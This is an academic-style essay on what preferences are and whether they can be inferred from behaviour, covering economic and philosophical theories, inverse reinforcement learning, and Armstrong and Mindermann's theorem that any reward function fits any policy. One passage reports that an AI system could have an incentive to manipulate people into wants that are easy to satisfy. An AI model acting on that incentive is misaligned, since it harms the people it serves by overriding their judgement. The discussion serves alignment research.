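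Another objection to revealed preference theory is that it makes explanations of choice circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that this objection relies on the wrong theory of explanation. On a unificationist theory, we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few patterns, as when a single utility function fits a thousand purchases. This reply works better for many purchases than for a single choice of dish. Treating the preference as a disposition to choose the dish helps a little with the single choice. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is also a thin explanation, but it rules out that the glass broke only because it was hit unusually hard.

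### Hausman's total comparative evaluations

Hausman arrives at his own account by asking what preferences must be like for economic theory to work. Economists assume that a person's preferences are complete, transitive, independent of context and fairly stable. They also assume that her preferences, together with her beliefs and the constraints on her, determine what she does. If so, her preferences must reflect everything else that affects her choices.

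In Hausman's sense, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, which means that it takes into account everything the person considers relevant. Suppose a man says that he would prefer to stay at home, but he has promised to visit his aunt. In everyday speech, he visits her despite his preference. In Hausman's sense, he prefers to visit her, because the evaluation includes his promise. A preference is also subjective, in that it ranks the options as the person understands them. It need not be selfish. Someone can prefer that one party control the Senate while knowing that the result will make no difference to her own life.

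Erik Angner objected in 2018 that nobody could form such evaluations, because weighing every relevant consideration for every pair of options would take an enormous amount of thought. He held that cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted this picture of the mind. Hausman concedes that some of his earlier wording encouraged Angner's reading. But he calls a ranking total to distinguish it from a partial one, such as a ranking of holidays by enjoyment alone. A total ranking can still rest on a whim and be abandoned after a minute's reflection. He agrees that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of all possible options. Attributing one to people is an idealisation that works tolerably well when, for example, someone is choosing from a short list of cars.

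This answers Angner, but it brings Hausman's account close to treating preferences as dispositions to choose, because he says that calling preferences "evaluations" means only that they are rankings that influence choices. His account still differs from Samuelson's, because Hausman's rankings work only together with beliefs and cover outcomes nobody gets to choose.

Thoma has a separate argument against treating the preferences of decision theory as mental states. She describes a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because coffee would make her nervous before an important meeting. A consistent ranking of her options must distinguish "coffee with no meeting ahead" from "coffee before a meeting", and do the same for every other circumstance that could matter. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes this detailed, since on the first morning the woman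 just wants coffee and isn't thinking about meetings.

Hausman replies that actual choices are no more detailed. The woman just drinks coffee one day and tea the next, and an economist with years of data would still be surprised when a sore throat made her choose tea. Beck suggests that her preference is the whole mechanism that leads to her choices, including the parts that only a meeting would activate. If economists observe her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea will fit all their data but misdescribe the mechanism. This is a problem for anyone who equates preferences with observed choices, but not for Thoma, who can say that the function is wrong about what the woman would choose.

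Guala argued in 2019 that people can attribute preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, to committees, animals and robots, even though their choices have quite different causes. Hausman finds this argument compelling and concludes that his own view covers only human preferences. He grants that Thoma's account is more general in this respect. Hausman's account is therefore part of a theory of human preferences, and a metatheory has to come from elsewhere.

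### Dietrich and List's argument for mentalism

Dietrich and List defend a form of mentalism that isn't limited to humans. Behaviourists about economics hold that preferences and beliefs are only ways of redescribing behaviour. Mentalists hold that they are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. The argument for mentalism has three premises:

1. The best theories of economic decisions are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, in the sense that these appear in every admissible model of the theories.
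2. In a normal science, one provisionally accepts that the things to which the best theories are committed are real, unless there are independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Preference reversals and framing effects are reasons to doubt the standard theory of choice, but they do less to undermine Dietrich and List's argument, which also counts newer theories that draw on psychology and still contain preferences and beliefs. The step from "real" to "mental" is more open to question. It relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. Preferences motivate actions and beliefs represent the world, so whatever plays these roles in an agent is, or at least very probably is, a mental state. Whether neurons or something else plays them is a separate question, which is why Dietrich and List also reject attempts to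 replace economics with brain science.

A behaviourist can agree that some real disposition motivates the agent's actions. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020) presents this as a general problem, arguing that functionalist hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, and that there is no sharp line between mentalists and behaviourists.

Dietrich and List's best case for a real difference is an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the biggest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. He has chosen medium over small and small over medium, which violates the weak axiom, but he isn't irrational. He may want not to be the person who takes the biggest apple, he may want his host's approval, or he may follow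 a rule of politeness. All three explanations fit what he did at the table, but they differ in what he would tell a friend afterwards and what he would do with nobody watching.

The example shows that a few observed choices don't determine a person's preferences. It less clearly favours mental states over dispositions, because what the guest would say to a friend and do in an empty room are also dispositions. An example that separated the two views would need two agents who behave alike in every possible situation but differ internally.

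### Does a preference have to feel like anything?

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. If a preference is a disposition to choose, he prefers radios to be on. Many people would hesitate to agree, since nothing about a playing radio has to appeal to him. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses this case along with Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. Heathwood is concerned with what makes a life go well, and turning on radios would do little for Quinn's life, however reliably he did it.

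One explanation is that Quinn lacks pleasure. According to the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. On this theory, a creature with no conscious experience would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt this. They think that someone could do her duty because she wants to, without taking any pleasure in it, and that we could learn that visiting aliens had desires before we knew whether they were conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes an intermediate position on belief. He thinks that a full believer has certain experiences as well as certain ways of acting and reasoning, and that a creature that acts and reasons in those ways without the experiences is a borderline case.

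The word "prefer" may just cover both dispositions and attractions. An economist who wants to predict sales can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone asking whether satisfying a preference benefits whoever has it.

### The intentional stance

The umbrella example was hard to interpret because a choice depends on both a belief and a desire. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose view Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, defined each in terms of the other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Neither definition can be applied alone, so an observer has to attribute a whole set of beliefs and desires and see whether the set fits the behavior.

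Interpretationists think this fitting is central to what preferences are. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. From the physical stance, we would calculate the computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we would rely on how its makers programmed it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what such an agent would do in its position. The intentional stance is usually the only practical one for somebody playing against it.

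Dennett held that if treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and that the same goes for its desires. In his view, there is no further fact about whether it really wants to win.

### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out what someone believes, wants and means by their words when nobody else knows their language. Davidson called this radical interpretation. Lewis, in a 1974 paper of that name, started from all the physical facts about a man named Karl and asked what would determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

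Suppose a stranger picks up an umbrella whenever dark clouds gather. One interpretation is that he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. Another is that he wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas draw the rain onto whoever carries them. His behaviour is rational on both interpretations, because it would get him what he wants if his beliefs were true. Assuming that he is rational rules out some interpretations, such as one on which he expects rain and carries an umbrella to stay dry despite thinking umbrellas useless. But it is compatible with both of the first two, because someone with an odd desire and a suitably odd belief can behave just as an ordinary person would.

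Davidson and Lewis therefore added a principle of charity. In Davidson's version, the interpreter should assume that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by her own standards. The stranger has stood under umbrellas before and stayed dry, so he presumably doesn't think they attract rain. In Lewis's version, the interpreter should attribute the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, given the life he has led. Dietrich and List also appeal to charity when they refuse to call Sen's dinner guest irrational.

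Interpretationists can use charity to answer the content question, because on their view a preference is for whatever the best interpretation takes it to be for. This often works well for people, because the interpreter and the person being interpreted have similar bodies and needs. It is much harder to say what an octopus ought to want, given the life it has led, and harder still to say what a company ought to want. Charity also doesn't help with the thermostat whose sensor is next to a hot lamp. If we interpret it as wanting the room at 20 degrees, we have to attribute a false belief about the room to it, but we don't if we interpret it as wanting the sensor at 20 degrees, so charity about beliefs favours the second interpretation. But the same argument would imply that every creature that an illusion can fool cares only about its own sensations.

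### When is the mental description the better one?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use two distinctions from the philosopher William Child, one of which is between constitutive and non-constitutive interpretationism. Constitutive interpretationists hold that having a desire consists in being interpretable as having it, while non-constitutive interpretationists hold only that the two always go together. The weaker claim is enough to determine which entities have preferences, but not what having a preference consists in.

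Child also distinguishes pure from supplemented interpretationism. On the pure version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if somebody can interpret it as having them. This seems to include far too many systems, since one can interpret a thermostat as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer, and then correctly predict that it will turn on the boiler. The supplemented version requires some further condition as well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute to Dennett the condition that the mental description must explain the system better than a description of it as a physical system or as an artefact.

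The thermostat fails this test. The rule "the switch closes when the sensor reads below 20" predicts everything that talk of beliefs and wants predicts. It is also shorter, and it covers the case of the hot lamp without attributing a mistake to anything. The woman who set the thermostat, by contrast, passes. On a cold evening she turns up the dial, fetches a blanket, closes the curtains and phones the boiler repairman. These acts have little in common physically, but a wish to be warm connects them all. Given that wish, she will probably try someone else if the repairman doesn't answer. Quinn's radio habit is more like the thermostat's behavior, provided that he never looks for radios or buys batteries for them.

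Whether a mental description is "better" seems to depend on who is doing the explaining. A chess computer's programmer may be able to predict its moves from the code, and Dennett considered Martians who could predict every human movement from physics. It would be strange if the existence of such Martians meant that humans had no preferences. Dennett's answer was that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could calculate each motion of the woman's hand, but they wouldn't see that she could have called for help in a hundred physically different ways, all serving the same end. On this view, whether the mental description is better depends on which patterns exist, not on the explainer's abilities. Mathematical versions of the intentional stance try to measure such patterns, but this still leaves open how much better the mental description has to be.

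### Preferences as inner representations

If preferences are dispositions or interpretations, an agent can have them without any particular internal workings. In his best-known objection to such views, Ned Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every conversation of a given length and looks up the next one. Within that length, it would converse as well as a person without thinking, so the two would behave alike but work differently inside. Most people feel that the machine believes and wants nothing. But the stored replies would outnumber the atoms in the universe, so a defender of dispositions can reasonably ask how much that intuition should count.

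Those who trust it tend towards representationalism, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, citing Schwitzgebel, describe as probably the majority view of belief among philosophers of mind. On this view, wanting the room to be warm means having an inner state that means "the room is warm" and tends to make you bring that about. Jerry Fodor required such states to have causal powers and contents that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. He also required the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people do what they think will get them what they want, to be largely true of these states.

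A thermostat setting of 20 arguably meets the first two conditions, because the room's temperature can match it or not, and the setting affects the boiler. It fails the third because the thermostat has no beliefs for the setting to combine with, so the setting can only ever lead to turning the boiler on.

Representationalists can explain why two people who act alike may want different things, which is hard for anyone who looks only at behaviour. But they must also explain what makes the woman's inner state about the room and not about the signals from her skin. Calling the state a representation doesn't explain this, so they still face the content question, now about a part of her brain rather than the whole person.

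### Entities without language or an inner model

The accounts differ on whether something needs an inner model to have preferences, and whether it needs a language. An inner model here means a state inside a system that represents how things are outside it.

| What a preference is | Possible without language? | Possible without an inner model? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choices (Samuelson) | Yes | Yes, if what it does counts as choosing |
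| What the agent would choose among the options as it sees them (Thoma) | Yes | Only if it can have beliefs without one |
| A total comparative evaluation (Hausman) | Only in Guala's wider sense of "preference" | Only in Guala's wider sense |
| A state with a motivating role (Dietrich and List) | Yes | Only if something else can do the work of beliefs |
| The best interpretation, for Davidson | No | No, if speech requires a model |
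| The best interpretation, for Dennett | Yes | Yes, if the mental description explains best |
| An inner representation (Fodor) | Yes, with an inner code | No |

Davidson is the exception in requiring language. He argued that having beliefs requires grasping that one could be mistaken, and that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp this. He also thought that without speech, too little determines what a belief is about. Suppose a dog chasing a cat barks up an oak, which is also the oldest tree in the garden. Nothing the dog does shows whether it thinks the cat is in the oak or in the oldest tree. This is a good reason to be modest about the details of what dogs think, but not to deny that the dog prefers chicken to biscuits. That preference can be real even if the dog has no way of distinguishing chicken from roast poultry.

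Committees and firms pose a different problem. They use language, and economists routinely attribute preferences to them, but no single mind does their thinking. A Fodorian could point to a written budget, which has content and causes people to spend money. Whether the budget is the firm's own representation, or only something its employees read and act on, depends on whether the firm does anything that the employees' individual beliefs and desires don't explain.

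## Can behaviour alone show what an agent prefers?

An observer who sees a man pick up an umbrella can't tell from this alone whether he wants to stay dry or to get wet, so interpretationists add a principle of charity. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved mathematically that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what the person wants without some further assumption. They also argued, less conclusively, that favouring simple explanations isn't enough.

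### Planners and reward functions

Their work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the system observes somebody's actions and tries to infer the reward function behind them. Researchers want the reward function partly because it can guide a machine in situations where there is no example to copy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

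Most of these methods assume that people act optimally, or that their mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and describe a person by a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while the planner of a forgetful or impatient person returns a worse one. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

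They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This makes the result stronger, because no further observation could add anything. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy can cover habits that depend on the past. Speech can also count as an action.

### Any reward function fits any policy

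Theorem 1 has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. And for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so p(R) = π. The second part only states what it means for p to be able to produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

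Seeing someone make a choice can leave an observer knowing no more about what she prefers. Suppose she chooses once between tea and coffee, and there are only three possible reward functions: tea is better, coffee is better, or they are equally good. A planner specifies which drink she takes under each reward function, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 3 × 8 = 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. If she takes tea, that rules out 4 of the 8 planners for each reward function. An observer who began by treating all 24 pairs as equally likely would therefore still give each reward function a probability of one third.

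Her choice becomes informative once the observer assumes something about the planner. Suppose people take the better drink 90% of the time and toss a coin when the drinks are equally good. Then seeing her take tea raises the probability that she likes tea better from 33% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 60%. The observer has to get the 90% from something other than her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an example of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

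### How much a helper could lose

A helper who doesn't know what she wants might look for a cautious policy that does fairly well whatever it turns out to be. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already proved a theorem that limits how well this can work. The regret of a policy π for a reward function R, written Reg(π, R), is the expected reward that the helper loses by following π instead of the best policy for R. If every reward function is possible, then for any policy π:

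max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Suppose the helper brings her one drink a day for ten days. Either tea is worth 1 point and coffee 0, or the reverse. If the helper always brings tea, it loses nothing in one case and 10 points in the other. If it alternates, it loses 5 points in both. Every drink that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the two losses always add up to 10, and the worst-case loss can't be less than 5. The general proof similarly pairs each reward function R with its opposite, 1 − R when rewards run from 0 to 1, and shows that a policy that does well on one must do badly on the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar theorem for the share of attainable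 value that a policy loses, also illustrated by a policy that alternates between two options and loses half.

Everitt and colleagues considered a robot whose reward signal may be wrong. If a house robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower and a much lower one for baking cakes, it can't tell which reward is the error. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to human behaviour by treating what a person does as a distorted version of what would be best for her. One of the NIPS reviewers of *Occam's razor* (2018) thought this step added little that was new and advised them to focus on simplicity.

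The bound applies only to the worst case. It doesn't imply that a helper will probably do badly, and it no longer holds if we can rule out enough reward functions, such as those under which people want the opposite of everything they work for.

### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Suppose a woman takes tea whenever she can choose between tea and coffee. Her friends say that she likes tea in the morning but would enjoy coffee more after lunch, when she orders tea out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three other explanations of her choices, which they call degenerate.

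| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "always tea" for every reward function | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing, and takes tea as a reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She dislikes tea and makes a mistake every time |

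All three explanations, like her friends', predict that she will take tea every time. But they imply different ways to help her. If the greedy explanation is right, a helper should bring tea. If the anti-greedy one is right, the helper should bring coffee, and if the indifferent one is right, either will do. If her friends are right, the helper should switch from tea to coffee after lunch.

The same construction works for any policy π. The reward function is 1 for whatever action π prescribes in a state and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner reproduces π exactly with this reward function, and the anti-greedy planner does so with its negative.

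The greedy explanation is an example of the familiar point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A stone that lies still maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still and 0 to everything else. Even the shopper whose fruit purchases violated the weak axiom maximises a function that gives 1 to the first basket in the first week and to the second basket in the second week. Saying that something maximises a utility function is therefore informative only if we limit what the function can depend on, for example by allowing it to depend on the fruit but not on the week. Without such limits, the claim is true of both the shopper and the stone, so it can't help us decide which entities have preferences.

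### Does it help to prefer the simplest explanation?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The degenerate explanations look contrived, so one might expect the principle to eliminate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest program for the woman's whole policy, covering everything she would ever do, has 1,000,000 bits. Her policy can be computed from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function. If the instruction to do this takes 50 bits, every compatible pair has at least 999,950 bits, because a shorter one would provide a program for her policy with fewer than 1,000,000. The indifferent pair consists of the program for her policy, an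 instruction to ignore the input, and a reward function that is always 0. If the last two take 100 bits, the pair has at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 150 bits of the shortest compatible pair, however complicated her policy is. The greedy pair is also short, since it adds to the program for her policy only an instruction to pick the highest number and a check of whether an action is the one her policy prescribes.

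Her behaviour is also consistent with her wanting the opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then applies p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So every explanation of her behaviour, including the correct one, has a counterpart of almost the same length in which she wants exactly the reverse.

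Theorem 1, the regret bound and the compatibility of the degenerate pairs are fully proved. The proofs of the results about length assume a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or negating a function, have short programs. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because one could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for her friends' explanation and every other explanation is extremely long. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount is huge for some pairs of languages. It is an open problem which languages count as reasonable. The assumption seems mild, because the basic operations take only a few lines in most standard languages.

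Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length would barely penalise the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring a simple reward function would favour the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible one, and requiring a simple planner would favour the greedy pair, whose planner is very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a woman who takes tea as a reflex on some days and greedily on others.

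### Is the reasonable explanation longer?

Occam's razor would still select her friends' explanation if it were shorter than the degenerate ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't shorter. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and they offer several arguments that such a pair is longer than it needs to be to fit the behaviour.

A reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about biases. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because nobody makes mistakes under the indifferent and greedy explanations, and every action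 is a mistake under the anti-greedy explanation.

Another argument is that people's judgements about rationality vary. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices conflict with expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any reasonable pair therefore depends partly on who drew it up, and a person's policy doesn't contain that information.

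Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because the woman's policy is also very complicated, since a human brain produces it. To support the conjecture, one would have to show that the reasonable pair is longer than the shortest program for her policy, not just that it is long. Perhaps the shortest way to predict her is to work out what she wants and then how she pursues it, including her habits. The reasonable pair would then be about as short as any, and the degenerate pairs would contain it with a little added. Occam's razor would even count against the pair with the reversed signs, because the two minus signs make it slightly longer. That difference could matter, because standard simplicity priors halve a hypothesis's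 probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold.

The argument from the long search isn't strong either, since physicists also lack a complete theory and don't conclude that simplicity is a bad guide.

The variation in people's judgements is better evidence. If it takes 200 independent yes-or-no decisions to determine which of the woman's habits are mistakes, and her policy settles none of them, then the reasonable pair needs about 200 bits that the degenerate pairs don't. The NIPS reviewer who had criticised this part of the draft as a strong, unjustified assumption found the later explanation convincing, but the claim is still a conjecture.

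Physicists could also "explain" the universe with a law that lists every event, and nobody takes this as an objection to Occam's razor. But a physicist who knew the outcome of every possible experiment would have nothing left to predict, whereas an observer who knew everything the woman would do would still have to decide what she wants. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts Dennett's intentional stance, which people adopt to predict behaviour, with a stance they adopt to find out which preferences to satisfy. The description that best predicts behaviour may not be the best one for finding out which preferences to satisfy.

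This creates a difficulty even if the conjecture is false. Scientists trust simple theories largely because such theories have predicted new results well. But all compatible pairs make the same predictions about what she will do, so no new observation of her behaviour could show that the shortest pair is the right one. Choosing it therefore requires an assumption about preferences that her behaviour doesn't support.

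### What observers gain by assuming a planner

Researchers normally avoid these problems by assuming that they know the planner, which leaves much less ambiguity. Doubling a reward function or adding a constant to it changes neither which actions are best nor what the person prefers, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities can disappear if the observer sees the person act optimally in enough different environments.

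*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what an observer can infer from a single environment, given a Boltzmann-rational planner. If the observer also knows how the environment works and how much the person discounts the future, her behaviour determines the reward function up to a "potential", a number Φ attached to each state. Two reward functions r and r′ then lead to the same behaviour if

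r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

where s is the state, a the action and β the discount factor. For example, if there is no discounting, one could add 5 points whenever she enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever she leaves it. The additions cancel out, so she has no new reason to go there. This leaves many reward functions possible, but Theorem 1 leaves all of them.

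How much observers can infer from behaviour depends on the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers observers watching someone who is still learning what is best. If they know only that her average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero, they can infer her preferred action in each state but nothing general about how she ranks the other actions. For example, a learner who tries tea, coffee and cocoa and settles on tea might rank coffee above cocoa or below it. If the learner follows the Boltzmann formula while she learns, observers can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she has been in each state. The paper also notes that the formula isn't a good model of people with limited abilities, because following it perfectly requires already knowing the exact value of each option.

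The ambiguity that Theorem 1 demonstrates with strange planners also arises between two ordinary ones. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine learning researchers have arrived at closely related models with the same formula for the probability of each choice. Suppose someone takes tea 88% of the time and coffee 12%. In the economists' models, she always takes the option that is best for her, and she sometimes takes coffee because of something only she can observe, such as how badly she slept. On the "noisily rational" interpretation common in machine learning, tea is always better, by 2 units in the formula, and the coffees are mistakes. Both interpretations fit the percentages perfectly, but replacing all her coffees with tea would help her only if the coffees were mistakes.

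### Alice's poker hand

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to look at how an agent works as well as what it does. Armstrong developed this reply in a series of posts about a poker player called Alice, an example that *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting confidently. She can call or fold. Her choice is hard to interpret because she may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to lose so that he is in a good mood later.

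If she wants money, she should call if she thinks her hand is better and fold if she thinks Bob's is. If she wants to lose, she should do the opposite. When she calls, Bob can infer that she either wants money and expects to win or wants him and expects to lose, but he can't tell which. He could ask her, but people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Her answer is also part of her policy, so the indifferent planner would produce it too.

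Armstrong admits in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that one could normally tell what Alice wants from the rest of her behaviour, such as how she responds when Bob flirts, what she confides to close friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. But he argues that people can use this evidence only because they already assume that Alice works much as they do. By Theorem 1, an agent that wants Bob could behave in every situation exactly like an Alice who wants money, though it wouldn't fit anyone's idea of a human being.

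Armstrong and Mindermann describe two simple programs that Alice might be running. The "money" program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The "love" program estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below 50%. If Alice has strong cards and Bob is confident, the money program might estimate 98% and the love program 20%, so both call. Someone who could read the code would say that the money program is trying to win and the love program is trying to lose.

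These two programs have different policies, however. If Alice has strong cards and Bob looks nervous, the money program calls and the love program folds. Testing the reply properly requires programs that always behave the same way. Suppose one program computes a number from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while another computes 1 minus that number and calls if the result is below 0.5. They will always make the same choice. If the second program's result is an estimate of the chance of losing, both programs are trying to win. If it is an estimate of the chance of winning, the second program is trying to lose and is terrible at judging cards. Naming the variable "chance of winning" doesn't settle what it represents.

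*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* tries to solve this problem by looking at how a component is connected to the rest of the agent and to the world. If a component reacts to Bob's behaviour, and corrects itself in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards, it is plausibly an estimate of how good Bob's hand is.

The post also describes a case from the word game Codenames. Bob gives the clue "aquatic" for "dolphin", but Alice's model of his associations is so bad that she picks "New York", and the model gets worse with each round. Considered alone, the model could just as well be a device for losing the game. But if it is part of a larger model of Bob that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, it seems more accurate to say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Armstrong thinks that when an agent's internal structure is rich enough, only a few interpretations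 will make sense.

Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what can be inferred from a policy. But Armstrong's claim is only a plausible conjecture. Anyone who looks inside Alice also faces the same content question as the representationalists.

### Assumptions that people share

Another reply is to accept that behaviour isn't enough and add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are more likely, or what counts as approximately rational, and we can't get them from observing the agent.

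The post *Three anchorings number attitude and taste* illustrates how people use such assumptions. People may pay more for chocolates after seeing a high but irrelevant number, when the seller is polite rather than rude, or when the chocolates are delicious rather than disgusting. Most people would call the effect of the number a bias and the effect of the taste a preference, but according to the post, they would probably disagree more about the rude seller. The pattern of behaviour is the same in all three cases, since a single detail changes the price, so people must be relying on a view about which details are worth caring about.

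These judgements matter most when someone can influence the behaviour being judged. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product. They may have been rational throughout and now want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden their judgement, making the purchases mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit everything people do. They also show that an AI system that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may have a reason to manipulate people, if doing so would give them wants that are very easy to satisfy.

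Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* suggests several sources of normative assumptions. One could examine the mental models that people use to judge a situation. One could treat regret and surprise as signs that things didn't go as expected. If the tea drinker sighs after lunch and wishes she had ordered coffee, that is evidence of a mistake. Or one could trust what people say only in certain conditions, for example when they are sober, relaxed and confiding in a computer, but not when they have an insecure job and are speaking in front of the whole office. Regret and speech are still behaviour, so using them doesn't require looking inside anyone's head, but it does require assuming that some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of preferences than others.

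A very general assumption may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also studied robots programmed to assume, correctly, that their reward signal is wrong in at most a few states. They constructed cases in which two standard designs still come close to the worst possible regret, because the robot can't identify the affected states and settles in one of them. Similarly, assuming only that people rarely make mistakes would be little help if their few mistakes could be about what matters most to them.

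Armstrong is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because people agree much more often than chance would predict that somebody is angry, or that being drunk makes people less rational. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so this agreement suggests that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem of learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because one could find out which assumptions people already use.

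A commenter on that post objected that this doesn't solve the problem, since the assumptions people use are no easier to identify than their preferences. Armstrong agreed, but thought we could identify both if we define preferences by the judgements people make within their mental models. The commenter replied that an observer would then have to decide which models are a person's own. When Alice imagines what Bob wants, for example, her brain contains a model of Bob that includes his preferences rather than her own. The commenter also doubted that neuroscientists could identify such models within ten years, but thought this was the most promising approach to learning human values.

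Armstrong and the commenter disagreed more deeply about whether the shared assumptions are evidence of what people want or part of what wanting is. Armstrong holds that they are part of the definition of human values, so there are no values to discover independently of them. The commenter argued that everyone's present judgement about a person could be wrong, because they might judge differently with more information and time to reflect. Armstrong shares this concern, which is partly why he gives weight to meta-preferences. But if a judgement that everyone shares can be mistaken, something else must make it true that the tea drinker wants coffee after lunch.

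The agreement Armstrong relies on is also among humans and about humans, so, like the principle of charity, it helps less in working out what an octopus or a company prefers.

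## How strongly does behaviour point to a goal?

A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wherever someone puts it seems to be after the cheese, and a mouse that wanders about at random doesn't. Several researchers have tried to measure this difference by asking how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it has a goal. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, but the answer is a matter of degree. Because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that every reward function is compatible with every policy, these researchers assume in advance how something with a goal would behave, and each measure is only as good as that assumption.

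### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time.

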